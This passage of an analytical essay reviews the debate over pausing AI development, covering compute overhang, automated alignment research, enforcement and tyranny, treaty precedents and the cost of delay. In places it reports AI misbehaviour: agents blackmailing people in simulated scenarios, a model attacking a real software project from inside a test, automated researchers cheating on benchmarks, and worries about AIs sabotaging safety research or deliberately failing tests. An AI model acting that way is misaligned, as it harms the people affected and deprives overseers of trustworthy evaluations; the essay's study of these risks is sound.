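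Colbourn also thought governments could leave chip development alone for the next few years. They could require the few large chipmakers and data centre companies to build in ways to detect oversized training runs and shut them down remotely, and keep lowering the permitted size as algorithms improved.

Karnofsky was much more worried about a pause that didn't restrict work on hardware and algorithms. In *We're Not Ready*, he described a temporary ban on large training runs during which companies kept building chips, improving algorithms and finding ways to get more out of finished models. The ban might then end without a formal repeal, because developers invented a way of scaling up that the law didn't cover or governments accepted safety measures that looked good but weren't sufficient. People might also decide that the pause's supporters had "cried wolf". He thought the result could be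 "extraordinarily fast progress", faster than if nobody had paused, with a more intense international race.

He tentatively supported an American law with these gaps, assuming that it was meant to last until there was a convincing way to limit the risks. He hoped such a law would show other countries how serious the danger was, and that better enforcement would follow. For him, the overhang was a reason to be careful about which partial pause to support. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause does harm because of the overhang from the claim that it merely does less good than it seems to. If a two-year pause leads to a surge that makes up one of those years, the world still has an extra year. Belrose needed to show that a pause does harm, but most of the evidence about catching up shows only that it does less good than it seems to.

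Including hardware in a pause would address the problem more directly, but it could hurt chipmakers. A commenter on *We're Not Ready* thought a hardware halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and badly damage TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its most advanced chips. The public might support a pause on training but oppose a halt on hardware. Another commenter replied that the damage would depend on the details, since the same companies might profit from building chips that governments could monitor. Alexander tried the idea in an online forecasting tool that put the arrival of transformative AI at 2040. When he changed the settings to severely limit everyone's computing power, the latest date he could get was 2070.

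### Who changed their mind because of it

People on both sides of the pause debate believed in the overhang. Belrose, an optimist, used it to argue against pausing. Karnofsky, who put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if developers built it soon on the current path, concluded that an ideal pause should also cover chips and algorithms. Colbourn concluded that a pause should have no end date. Stein-Perlman wanted a high ceiling that rose steadily. They all accepted that a sudden release would be dangerous, and those who expected alignment to be hard tried to design a pause that would avoid one.

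But some people who were fairly worried about alignment also had doubts about a pause. Chris Leong disputed Belrose's claim that alignment was going well, yet wrote that her essay had made him more pessimistic about a pause, partly because it wasn't clear how much extra time there would be at the end. Steven Byrnes, who criticized her white box argument at length, was "weakly against the pause too". Scher put the chance of doom at about 40 percent, all things considered, but his essay of 23 September was titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better". In the comments on Belrose's essay, he wrote that he valued extra time before transformative AI almost entirely for its effect on existential risk, a view that gives no reason to want a delay that makes the last stretch more dangerous.

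These are exceptions to Manheim's rule that optimists oppose pausing and pessimists don't. They also suggest that arguing about the overhang was more useful than arguing about the difficulty of alignment. *Let's think about slowing down AI* had already listed the idea that faster work now makes progress smoother later among the common reasons for not slowing down, so people came to the debate with it in mind. Even so, Leong changed his view of a pause after reading one essay about the overhang, while nobody in the long threads about GPT-4's values seems to have changed their views much.

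Later proposals have tended to avoid a single stop and restart. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends slowing developers down within the range of capabilities where safety work does the most good, using controls that regulators can adjust as evidence comes in. Larsen, who wasn't advocating a pause in 2023, co-wrote a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI labs more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. If chips kept improving at Belrose's rate, a dollar would buy about forty times as much computing power in 2040 as in July 2026.

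## Whether safety research needs stronger models

Belrose's first objection to a pause, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, was that it would harm alignment research. If nobody could train anything stronger than GPT-4, researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models. People at the big AI labs had been making similar arguments.

The claim that safety research needs stronger models can mean that researchers need to study such models, or that they need the models to do some of the research for them. People can believe either without the other. The difference affects when they should want a pause, because a model can be worth studying long before it can do useful research.

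### Stronger models to study

Belrose wrote that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so engineers need feedback. They watch how the system behaves, correct it and watch again. She thought a pause would break this loop by leaving researchers with models they could already align "pretty well", with little left to correct.

Belrose also pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on the web forum LessWrong, and occasionally ran toy experiments. She called this period the last "pause" and thought it had produced very little. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had admitted that its efforts had failed, and most people now saw Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which a machine has to learn what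 a person wants, as irrelevant to modern AI. She thought some of the theory may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expected another pause to bring a "winter" in which false speculation became orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments to refute it.

Several commenters disputed this history. Steven Byrnes thought the Institute's admission was partly facetious, and said it had wound down one undisclosed programme while continuing others. Rafael Harth pointed out that the failure of the Institute's approach doesn't show that current approaches work, since one would expect it to fail if alignment is as hard as the Institute believed. Chris Leong added that very few people had worked on alignment in those years, and that later experimenters had inherited many of their concepts. Tom McGrath sided with Belrose, saying he would take one year of current progress over ten years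 of pre-2018 research.

Zach Furman, another commenter, agreed that the older work had probably been less useful but doubted that the reason still applied. He thought the work had suffered because researchers hadn't known what kind of system would lead to advanced AI. By 2023 most people expected it to be deep learning, perhaps with modifications, so what researchers learned from GPT-4 should carry over at least partly to its successors.

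Furman's reply is good, and Belrose's favourite success, RLHF, also counts against her account of the history. It dates from 2017, in the middle of the supposed pause. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced it by training simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, the sort of toy experiment she dismissed. However, nobody could tell how well it would work on a capable language model until one existed, so the example also shows why researchers want better models.

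The bigger problem is that capabilities research continued throughout those years, so slow progress on alignment meant falling further behind. In a real pause, as the commenter Jack Malde observed, capabilities research would stop too. If alignment research ran at half speed during a two-year pause, the world would still reach dangerous AI with an extra year's worth of alignment research done. A pause would leave the field worse prepared only if new mistakes outweighed new knowledge. Belrose thought this was possible, but when Leong pressed her, she made the weaker claim that research would get "considerably lower quality" without literally reverting to pure theory.

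### How much work was left on existing models

Byrnes asked Belrose whether she really believed there was no alignment research left to do at current levels of capability. He thought there was plenty. He said his own research, which didn't involve language models, could have been done in 2017, and so could a well-regarded project led by Paul Christiano on getting AI systems to report what they know. Greg Colbourn guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of empirical work. A commenter called Larks thought there was enough work for about six months, after which developers could allow a little more progress to test the results.

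Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought* that the alignment researchers he had asked "still have their hands full with GPT-4", though he had talked to only a few and wanted a broader survey. Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready*, also thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from 2023's models.

Published research now provides some evidence. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 analysis, collected 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. It used a language model to judge how far each one's main result depended on frontier models, the most capable available at the time. The language model could score 477 of them. The "most cited" column covers the top quarter by citations per year.

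| What the main result needed | All scored work | Most cited work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only non-frontier models | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but weren't necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The answer also depends on the kind of research. None of the 43 theoretical works needed a frontier model or got much help from one, and the same was true of 86.5 percent of the 104 works on interpretability. Evaluations of what models can do benefited much more. Research on monitoring and controlling AI systems that might misbehave needed frontier models most often, in 8.9 percent of works, probably because a weak model can't resist the controls well enough to test them.

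These figures are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the labs' position. Anthropic had cited the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for its existence, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Both companies also had a commercial reason to believe that safety research needs frontier models.

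But the figures don't refute Belrose, because frontier models kept improving. The analysis counts a 2025 paper as not needing a frontier model if its result also held on a weaker model from the same year, which could still be well ahead of GPT-4. In one study, AI agents blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. The analysis classed frontier models as helpful but unnecessary for that study, partly because DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of trials in the main scenario. DeepSeek-R1 came out nearly two years after GPT-4, so researchers would not have had it under a pause that held every model at GPT-4's level.

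Losing this kind of research doesn't always make AI less safe, though, because a pause can also prevent the behavior being studied. Nobody could have studied the hacking that AISI saw from Mythos 5 by experimenting on GPT-4, but under a pause, Mythos 5 would not have existed.

### Stronger models to do the research

Belrose also argued that if progress stays gradual, researchers can use each generation of AIs, once tested, to help align the next.

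OpenAI had made this its official plan two months before the debate. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that nobody knew how to control an AI much smarter than people, since existing methods depended on human supervision. OpenAI wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To make sure this researcher was itself aligned, OpenAI would use AI to help judge work that people found hard to evaluate, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal states, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. *AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, explained that the automated researcher would then align a somewhat more capable system, which would align an even more capable one, and so on.

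OpenAI promised its Superalignment project 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far and gave it four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, confirmed the mid-2027 deadline in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, then joined Anthropic to continue similar work. The idea outlasted the team, and by November 2026, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) described using AI to speed up safety research as the labs' main strategy for alignment.

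Pessimists reply that an AI able to do the hard part of alignment may already be dangerous. RobertM came close to this argument in the comments on Belrose's essay, where he suggested that alignment, in the sense he cared about, might be inseparable from the kind of general intelligence that makes an AI dangerous. If so, developers can't test for alignment in a weaker, safer model, and the first AI able to do useful alignment research would also be the first that might be dangerous.

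Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the same weakness in a chain of AI agents. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people do less of the work at each step. Agent 0 must be trustworthy, because an agent with hidden goals could sabotage the research meant to check its successors. Even with a trustworthy Agent 0, errors could accumulate. If each safety assessment had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, ten in a row would have only about a 60 percent chance of all being right.

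The plan therefore relies on an AI that is clever enough to help but weak enough for people to check, which is roughly why OpenAI aimed for human level. But Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, think the plan could fail even with such an AI, and without any sabotage. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will also be mistakes a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is in a test. And a thousand experiments run by copies of one model may share the same blind spot, so they provide much less evidence than they seem to. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here people might discover them only after they have deployed a misaligned AI.

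### The record of AI researchers so far

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported a test of the idea on a small scale. In the experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. Researchers scored each teaching method by how much of the gap it recovered:

**share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)**

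Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97 percent, for about $18,000. The difference is striking even though the copies worked 800 hours in total, more than twice what two people could work in a week without sleeping.

Their best method worked less well in other settings. It recovered 94 percent of the gap on new maths tasks but only 47 percent on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Some of the AI researchers also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

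In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The methods worked for all ten, both on the benchmarks the copies were optimising for and on one they had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Another copy of Opus 4.8 monitored 1,601 research runs and found cheating in 2.4 percent, which the researchers excluded.

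Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the AI's winning entry was the best of about 150, some of which would have scored well by luck. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* contrasts 85 percent of the safety gap closed by the AI with an average of 20 percent for six people. It also reports a fairer comparison, in which the AI's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

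The study also came close to what Belrose described. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours finding ways to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can now do a useful part of aligning a stronger one. But the scores cover only those ten problems, and Anthropic didn't check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That omission is serious because rewarding models for finishing tasks may be what teaches them to take reckless shortcuts.

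In all this work, somebody had already decided what to measure, and the AI had to raise that number, which frmsaul calls a "number-go-up" task. Chen and colleagues found that giving the AI a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve its results, whereas the experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) indicated that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because people supplied the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' August study, while the task in *Aligning Autoresearch* was to create them. In its full account of the April experiment, Anthropic likewise concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

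This matters for the comparison with capabilities research, which consists largely of improving measurable scores. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate alignment experiments at about the same time as capabilities research, because they need much the same skills. He thinks conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment means and how to measure it, will be harder to automate because there is no reliable way to tell whether it is making progress. None of these experiments measured how much AI speeds up capabilities research, so they can't show which side gains more. But if Cotton-Barratt is right, AI will automate capabilities research before it automates conceptual alignment work.

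### Pausing now or saving the pause for later

People who think researchers need stronger models, in either sense, have a reason to delay a pause. The surgical and conditional proposals would both delay it, and the anonymous researcher said one advantage of waiting was more time with powerful models. The researcher also expected a later pause to last longer, because clearer signs of danger would make governments more willing to act.

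Suppose there will be only one pause, lasting a year, and researchers learn three times as much per month from the last safe models as from GPT-4. Waiting to pause then yields more research on average if the chance of starting the pause in time is above one in three. If AI assistance made the later research ten times as productive instead, a chance above one in ten would be enough. Someone who thinks GPT-4 can keep researchers busy for years would see much less advantage in waiting, and might want to pause immediately.

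AI assistance could also make the right moment to pause easier to miss. If models speed up capabilities research too, they may be useful for safety research for only a few months before they become dangerous.

People might not recognise the right moment to pause. A conditional pause relies on tests, and Alexander noted that some people expect an AI to become able to do harm from inside a walled-off test environment. The anonymous researcher thought there was a negligible chance of getting an AI that could escape during testing, or deliberately fail the tests, before getting one that passed 10 of ARC Evals' 12 tasks, so the pause would start in time. One commenter was less sure and wanted a larger safety margin, because progress elsewhere might soon bring other developers to the same level. The commenter also asked whether tests with a large enough margin should already have triggered a pause.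 The researcher replied that better algorithms were a problem for an immediate pause as well, and that regulators could keep testing the strongest models during a pause and tighten the rules if necessary.

Mythos 5 attacked a real software project from inside a test, which makes the worry about testing less hypothetical. The case was mild, since the model didn't have to escape from anything.

Developers might also recognise the point where AI helps alignment most and still fail to stop there. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher reported that AI agents had sped up research more than expected, with a step change in the previous six months. The researcher still didn't endorse racing ahead to that point and then halting, because momentum makes a halt slower.

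Karnofsky hadn't favoured a pause a few years earlier. By 2023 he thought models were good enough to teach researchers a great deal, and he found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger one would be catastrophically dangerous. He therefore saw less benefit and more risk in delaying a pause. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so a pause in 2023 would have started well before the last safe moment, and researchers would have spent the pause studying models that could teach them much less than later ones. But Karnofsky had said only that he couldn't rule the danger out, and nobody in 2023 had a test that could.

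## Enforcement, tyranny and the cost of delay

Someone who expects alignment to fail can still oppose a pause because they think governments couldn't enforce one for long, or that any government able to do so would be a tyranny. Barnett made the fullest case of this kind in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He asked what would happen if nobody ever lifted a pause, and set aside brief pauses.

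### How a pause could outlast its purpose

Barnett estimated a 10–50 percent chance that society would impose a legal restriction on advanced AI that had no fixed end date and delayed the technology's spread by more than ten years. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

Some past moratoriums ended quickly, while others led to longer bans. Biologists soon lifted the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which the Future of Life Institute had cited as a precedent. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and Barnett thought it unclear whether countries would ever lift their bans on cloning humans.

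He could imagine governments banning AI outright, or regulating it so strictly that nobody could build it. He thought strict regulation had partly done this to American nuclear power, whose capacity has been flat since about 1990, though one commenter blamed badly managed construction projects more than regulation. Governments could also extend a pause they had meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a programme to close all its reactors.

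The German case is a little less striking than it sounds, because the Fukushima accident revived an existing plan. Germany had legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had only postponed it in 2010. But an AI pause would also attract people with their own reasons for extending it, and Barnett mentioned those who fear for their jobs or like things as they are.

One commenter put the chance of a worldwide pause at zero, arguing that ten governments would have to agree. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would is about one in ten million. Another commenter objected that these decisions aren't independent, since every government can see the same evidence about AI. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance would be 20 percent. Barnett's range is therefore reasonable only if governments' decisions are quite closely correlated.

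### From cheap training to a police state

Barnett argued that a long pause would get harder to enforce every year. He used an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to conclude that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Once somebody had trained such a system, others could copy it cheaply and might be able to run it on consumer devices.

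GPT-4's training used about twenty times as many operations, and GPT-4 was well short of human level, so the $1 million figure assumes much better algorithms. Barnett said his argument required only the modest claim that algorithms would eventually match the brain's efficiency. He cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision had halved roughly every nine months. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years. The price of computation had also halved every two to three years since 1945. If that continued, even an international ban that made chips eleven times as expensive to produce would be offset in seven to ten years, when prices would return to their old level.

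Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping algorithmic progress would require governments to police what people ordinarily consider free speech. Governments would also have to police one another, because a country that broke the agreement might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Barnett pointed out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admitted he was uncertain. To illustrate such a state, he quoted Nick Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a device everyone must wear around their neck so that officials can watch and listen to them.

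Barnett's trends come from a world where people were free to improve chips and algorithms, which weakens the argument. A commenter suggested that if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, companies would have much less reason to develop better ones. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, expected algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent moved to other industries.

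The anonymous researcher from an AI lab thought governments could ban the research itself. They could monitor large groups of researchers, published papers and big computing clusters without spying on everyone. Governments would need extreme surveillance only once a small group could build dangerous AI from public techniques with little computing power. The researcher thought it very unlikely that anyone would build it that way.

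More recent experience supports part of each view. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, unlike computers in the 1970s, which were getting smaller and more widely distributed. Governments can find a huge data centre much more easily than a laptop. But a long pause has to hold AI at a fixed level of ability, and any fixed level gets cheaper to reach over time, even if the most powerful systems become more expensive. Enforcement might therefore be fairly easy for the first few years and very hard later.

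Barnett's fear of tyranny also had a limit. He agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think anybody had strong enough evidence of one, and the anonymous researcher agreed. So his beliefs about alignment still mattered, because enough evidence of danger would change his conclusion.

He compared pause supporters to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist who argued in the late 1940s for threatening Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell thought nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable, but later changed his mind. A commenter replied that it was too early to say Russell had been wrong.

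### Whether governments would go that far

Stein-Perlman thought global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that a pause would increase the risk only slightly. Even if an indefinite pause required global totalitarianism, he argued, people and states would almost certainly rather give up the pause. Barnett was baffled by the phrase "extremely unlikely", since about 26 percent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies and totalitarian states had been enormously influential in the twentieth century.

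These figures show that tyranny is common within countries, but the dispute was about whether a pause would lead to worldwide tyranny. The existence of autocracies doesn't show that democracies would accept constant surveillance to keep AI from improving.

In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorships here. He wrote that global treaties fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, as with the Kyoto climate agreement. Many people disliked AI enough to support a ban, but he expected their support to disappear once the ban affected their laptops and gaming computers. He joked that governments would end up restricting punch cards, because they would have to restrict weaker and weaker machines as training got cheaper.

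If Stein-Perlman and Alexander are right, a pause is more likely to collapse than to become a tyranny. That would weaken the case for Barnett's main fear but strengthen the objection that capability could jump suddenly when a pause ends.

Alexander was less sure that a long ban would need a police state. He wrote that California had effectively stopped people from building houses, and that a century earlier nobody would have thought that possible without a police state. Barnett replied that the Supreme Court had upheld zoning in 1926 and that people at the time did worry about where it might lead. He also thought the cases were very different, because a housing ban can have exceptions, while banning AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Alexander concluded with "maybe". He thought regulation might slow progress in chips and algorithms so much that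 training AI on a laptop never became possible, which he considered more likely than a global police state.

Heninger developed this idea with the example of nuclear power in the United States, where regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, and the rest of society carried on. He suggested that someone in 1978 who learned that no new plant would be built until 2023 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. He listed other technologies that people had held back with ordinary institutions, including geoengineering and human genetic modification. Most of these restrictions had lasted about 50 years, so he considered them useful evidence about a 100-year pause but not about a 1,000-year one. He also doubted that a police state would last 1,000 years, since each new generation would have to believe in it.

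Heninger's examples suggest that Barnett's conclusion is too strong for a pause of several decades. But few of those technologies were expected to be nearly as profitable as advanced AI, and Heninger acknowledged that software is unusually easy to copy and to work on remotely. He replied that policymakers can't tell in advance whether the profits expected from AI are real or hype.

### What the treaty precedents show

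Belrose thought an arms race would prevent any global pause, because each country would gain so much by staying out or cheating. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that the ban on chemical weapons was a poor precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons. She expected countries to rush to develop it, as they had with the atomic bomb.

Manheim argued in the comments that arms control had worked repeatedly, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the SALT and START agreements between Washington and Moscow. He said nuclear weapons had been "mostly well contained" without a world dictatorship. Gerald Monroe, another commenter, replied that the great powers had accepted limits only after building enormous arsenals, and that SALT mainly saved them money. He claimed that nobody in the past 150 years had effectively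 banned a very powerful technology that was profitable or militarily useful in the short term, and offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim couldn't find an exception.

Manheim suggested two examples. Countries had banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, even though many industries relied on them and the substitutes cost more. They had also banned human cloning through a United Nations declaration, despite cloning's promise for science and medicine. He admitted that neither example was exactly what Monroe had in mind.

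Neither CFCs nor cloning is a very close parallel to AI. Industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals, but a country that gives up advanced AI has no obvious substitute. The UN declaration on cloning isn't legally binding, and no government was relying on cloning for its security. Biological weapons, which Heninger discussed, might be a better example. No country openly has a biological weapons programme, so the taboo is strong. But the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing such weapons and went on developing them in secret.

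The nuclear treaties are good evidence that rivals can negotiate limits and check each other's compliance, but weaker evidence that the leading powers will give up a decisive technology before any of them has it, as an AI pause requires. Manheim partly conceded this. According to *Pause For Thought*, Monroe convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than the nuclear comparison had led him to think, though he still expected countries to want to preserve the status quo.

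Manheim had a better answer to the claim that a failed attempt would do harm. He could hardly think of a treaty that had backfired, although most achieved less than hoped. He thought even the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war but didn't end it, had changed international relations a great deal. Alexander added that governments could negotiate a pause and sign only if enough others did. They could therefore hold talks even if they expected China to refuse, though its refusal would be a reason not to pause alone.

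Some people who opposed a pause supported the monitoring needed to verify one. Monroe wanted governments to know where every large cluster of AI chips was, which model was running on it, and who was paying. He saw this as a way to contain escaped AIs without slowing the labs down. Governments could use the same records to check whether anyone was breaking a limit on training.

### A pause in only some countries

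Belrose thought it much more likely that the United States and some allies would pause while everyone else continued. Besides the illegal labs and the brain drain, she expected governments outside the pause to invest heavily in AI while they had a chance to get ahead. Developers in the paused countries would look for loopholes, for example by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She also expected the paused countries to quarrel over when to resume, and their relations with countries outside the pause to turn hostile. She quoted Yudkowsky's advice that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

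She said she was probably wrong about some of this. The loopholes would also leave a smaller backlog to cause a sudden jump later. But her main point doesn't depend on every prediction coming true. If the countries that pause are more careful than those that don't, even a well-enforced national pause gives the less careful countries a larger share of AI development.

Many people worried most about China. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander explained the worry that if America paused and China didn't, China would catch up while America stayed roughly where it was. He was less worried himself, because China had until then mostly copied American advances, and he wasn't sure it could make its own.

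Heninger also doubted that research would simply move abroad. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places with skilled people, investors and stable laws, and these clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. This fits Alexander's guess about China, although China had many more leading AI researchers than a typical haven from regulation would.

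In an email to Alexander, Stein-Perlman gave a different reason for worrying about China. He wanted the leading labs to be few and friendly with each other, so that they could avoid racing when AI became dangerous, and he thought this would be easier if they were all in one country. He was mostly not assuming that China had worse values or less careful labs. He also feared that the US would notice China catching up and end its pause early, releasing all the computing power it had been holding back.

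People who took the argument about China seriously could draw different conclusions from it. Those who expected competent rivals to build safe AI mainly feared losing power to them. Stein-Perlman feared a larger and less friendly race. Bensinger thought it hardly mattered who built the first smarter-than-human system, so he saw the argument mostly as a reason to get everybody to stop.

### Concentrated power without a pause

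Belrose recommended Pope's essay to readers who wanted to know more about the danger of tyranny. But Pope was mostly worried about the tyranny that AI might cause *without* a pause.

He thought AIs would be much easier to control than people because their owners can retrain them, test them in millions of situations and reset them, and because AIs have no legal rights. A ruler or a corporation now needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. With AI, either could turn money directly into loyal, intelligent workers. He wrote that GPT-4 was already good enough to search people's messages for forbidden opinions, so a government would mainly need a way to collect the messages. He feared that if enough power were centralised in this way, societies might never recover.

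Alignment optimism makes this problem worse. If AIs reliably do what their owners want, a dictator's AIs will do what the dictator wants.

Pope didn't think a pause would necessarily increase centralisation. A pause that applied equally to all the leading labs would probably reduce centralisation by letting others catch up, while one that applied to only half of them would let the other half pull further ahead. Slowing down hardware might also help smaller developers, since they can't afford as many chips. He worried more about a regulator with broad power to reject uses of AI that it disliked. People would compete to control the regulator, and it would have a strong interest in never admitting that anyone had solved alignment.

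This conflicts with the argument about China. A pause lets others catch up, which Pope saw as an advantage and Alexander and Stein-Perlman saw as a drawback. Pope made an exception for China because it was already powerful, authoritarian and ahead of most Western countries in AI. But the general disagreement remains, and neither side can settle it by studying alignment, because it depends on whether they fear one dominant developer more than many competing ones.

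Pope had expected a handful of rich organisations to build the most capable systems. Three years later, *All Watched Over* similarly warns that the few parties able to pay for these systems may capture all the economic value they create. It adds that concentrated power, held by those parties or by AI itself, could be the "default path". If so, a fair assessment of a pause would weigh the tyranny it might cause against the tyranny that might arise without it.

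### Whether to ask the public for help

Elmore and the anonymous researcher agreed that public campaigns could influence AI policy, but they expected opposite results.

Elmore thought AI safety groups had relied too heavily on working inside companies and government. She had come from animal advocacy, where protesters make companies more willing to deal with moderate groups. She also saw slow regulation as an opportunity. In the United States, federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete legally required environmental assessments for certain projects. She wrote that if dangerous AI might be only five years away, a few extra years would be a "godsend".

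The researcher feared that a campaign would achieve the wrong thing. A message to the public has room for about five words, so people would demand an unconditional pause even if a conditional one was better. Labs would then do safety work that looked good instead of work that helped, and might replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff. For example, if the public turned against RLHF and governments made it very difficult to use, labs might switch to having AIs improve themselves, which the researcher thought would be much worse. Because the researcher believed that the best alignment work happened inside the labs, this danger alone was enough to decide the question.

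Elmore planned to leave the details to legislators and thought "Pause AI" was too simple to misinterpret in a harmful way. The researcher replied that this drastically underestimated people's ability to misinterpret things. A lab employee may overrate the lab's work, but the researcher had found a real gap in Elmore's plan, since legislators under pressure may choose whatever is easiest to explain.

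Elmore also acknowledged that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might reject the policy overnight. But she expected AI to become a political issue anyway, and thought that if safety advocates stayed quiet, the companies would tell the public what to think. She also thought waiting would make a pause harder to achieve, because people who had come to depend on AI would be less willing to stop it.

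This dispute continued as the movement grew. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes OpenAI locking down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that a man linked to an attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack. These incidents can damage a movement's reputation, but they provide little evidence about whether a popular and peaceful campaign would produce bad policy, which was the researcher's main fear.

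### What a delay would cost

Even if governments enforced a pause without tyranny, it would delay any benefits of advanced AI. Barnett thought such AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for disease and ageing.

People who worry about existential risk often answer with an argument from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If every future life counts, each year of delay loses an enormous number of good lives, but a catastrophe would lose all future good lives. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, should care much more about making the technology safe than about getting it quickly.

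Barnett objected to four assumptions that he thought this argument needed:

- Twice as many good lives are twice as valuable.
- Replacing everyone alive today with different people would be no great loss.
- Delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation will be.
- Benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits now.

He thought the evidence for the third assumption was weak. If human values are so fragile that a slightly wrong AI would ruin the future, a million years of cultural and biological change might ruin it too. This is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but it has little force against a delay of five years. For a short pause, the second assumption matters much more, because millions of people would die during it.

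Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers only those people. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, his figures of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it mean that people alive today gain expected years of life whenever

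**(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is also easy to misuse in an argument about pausing, because it compares launching now with *never* launching. The next table compares launching now with launching later, using the same life expectancies and a constant death rate during the wait. It shows how much a delay must reduce the risk before people alive today benefit on balance.

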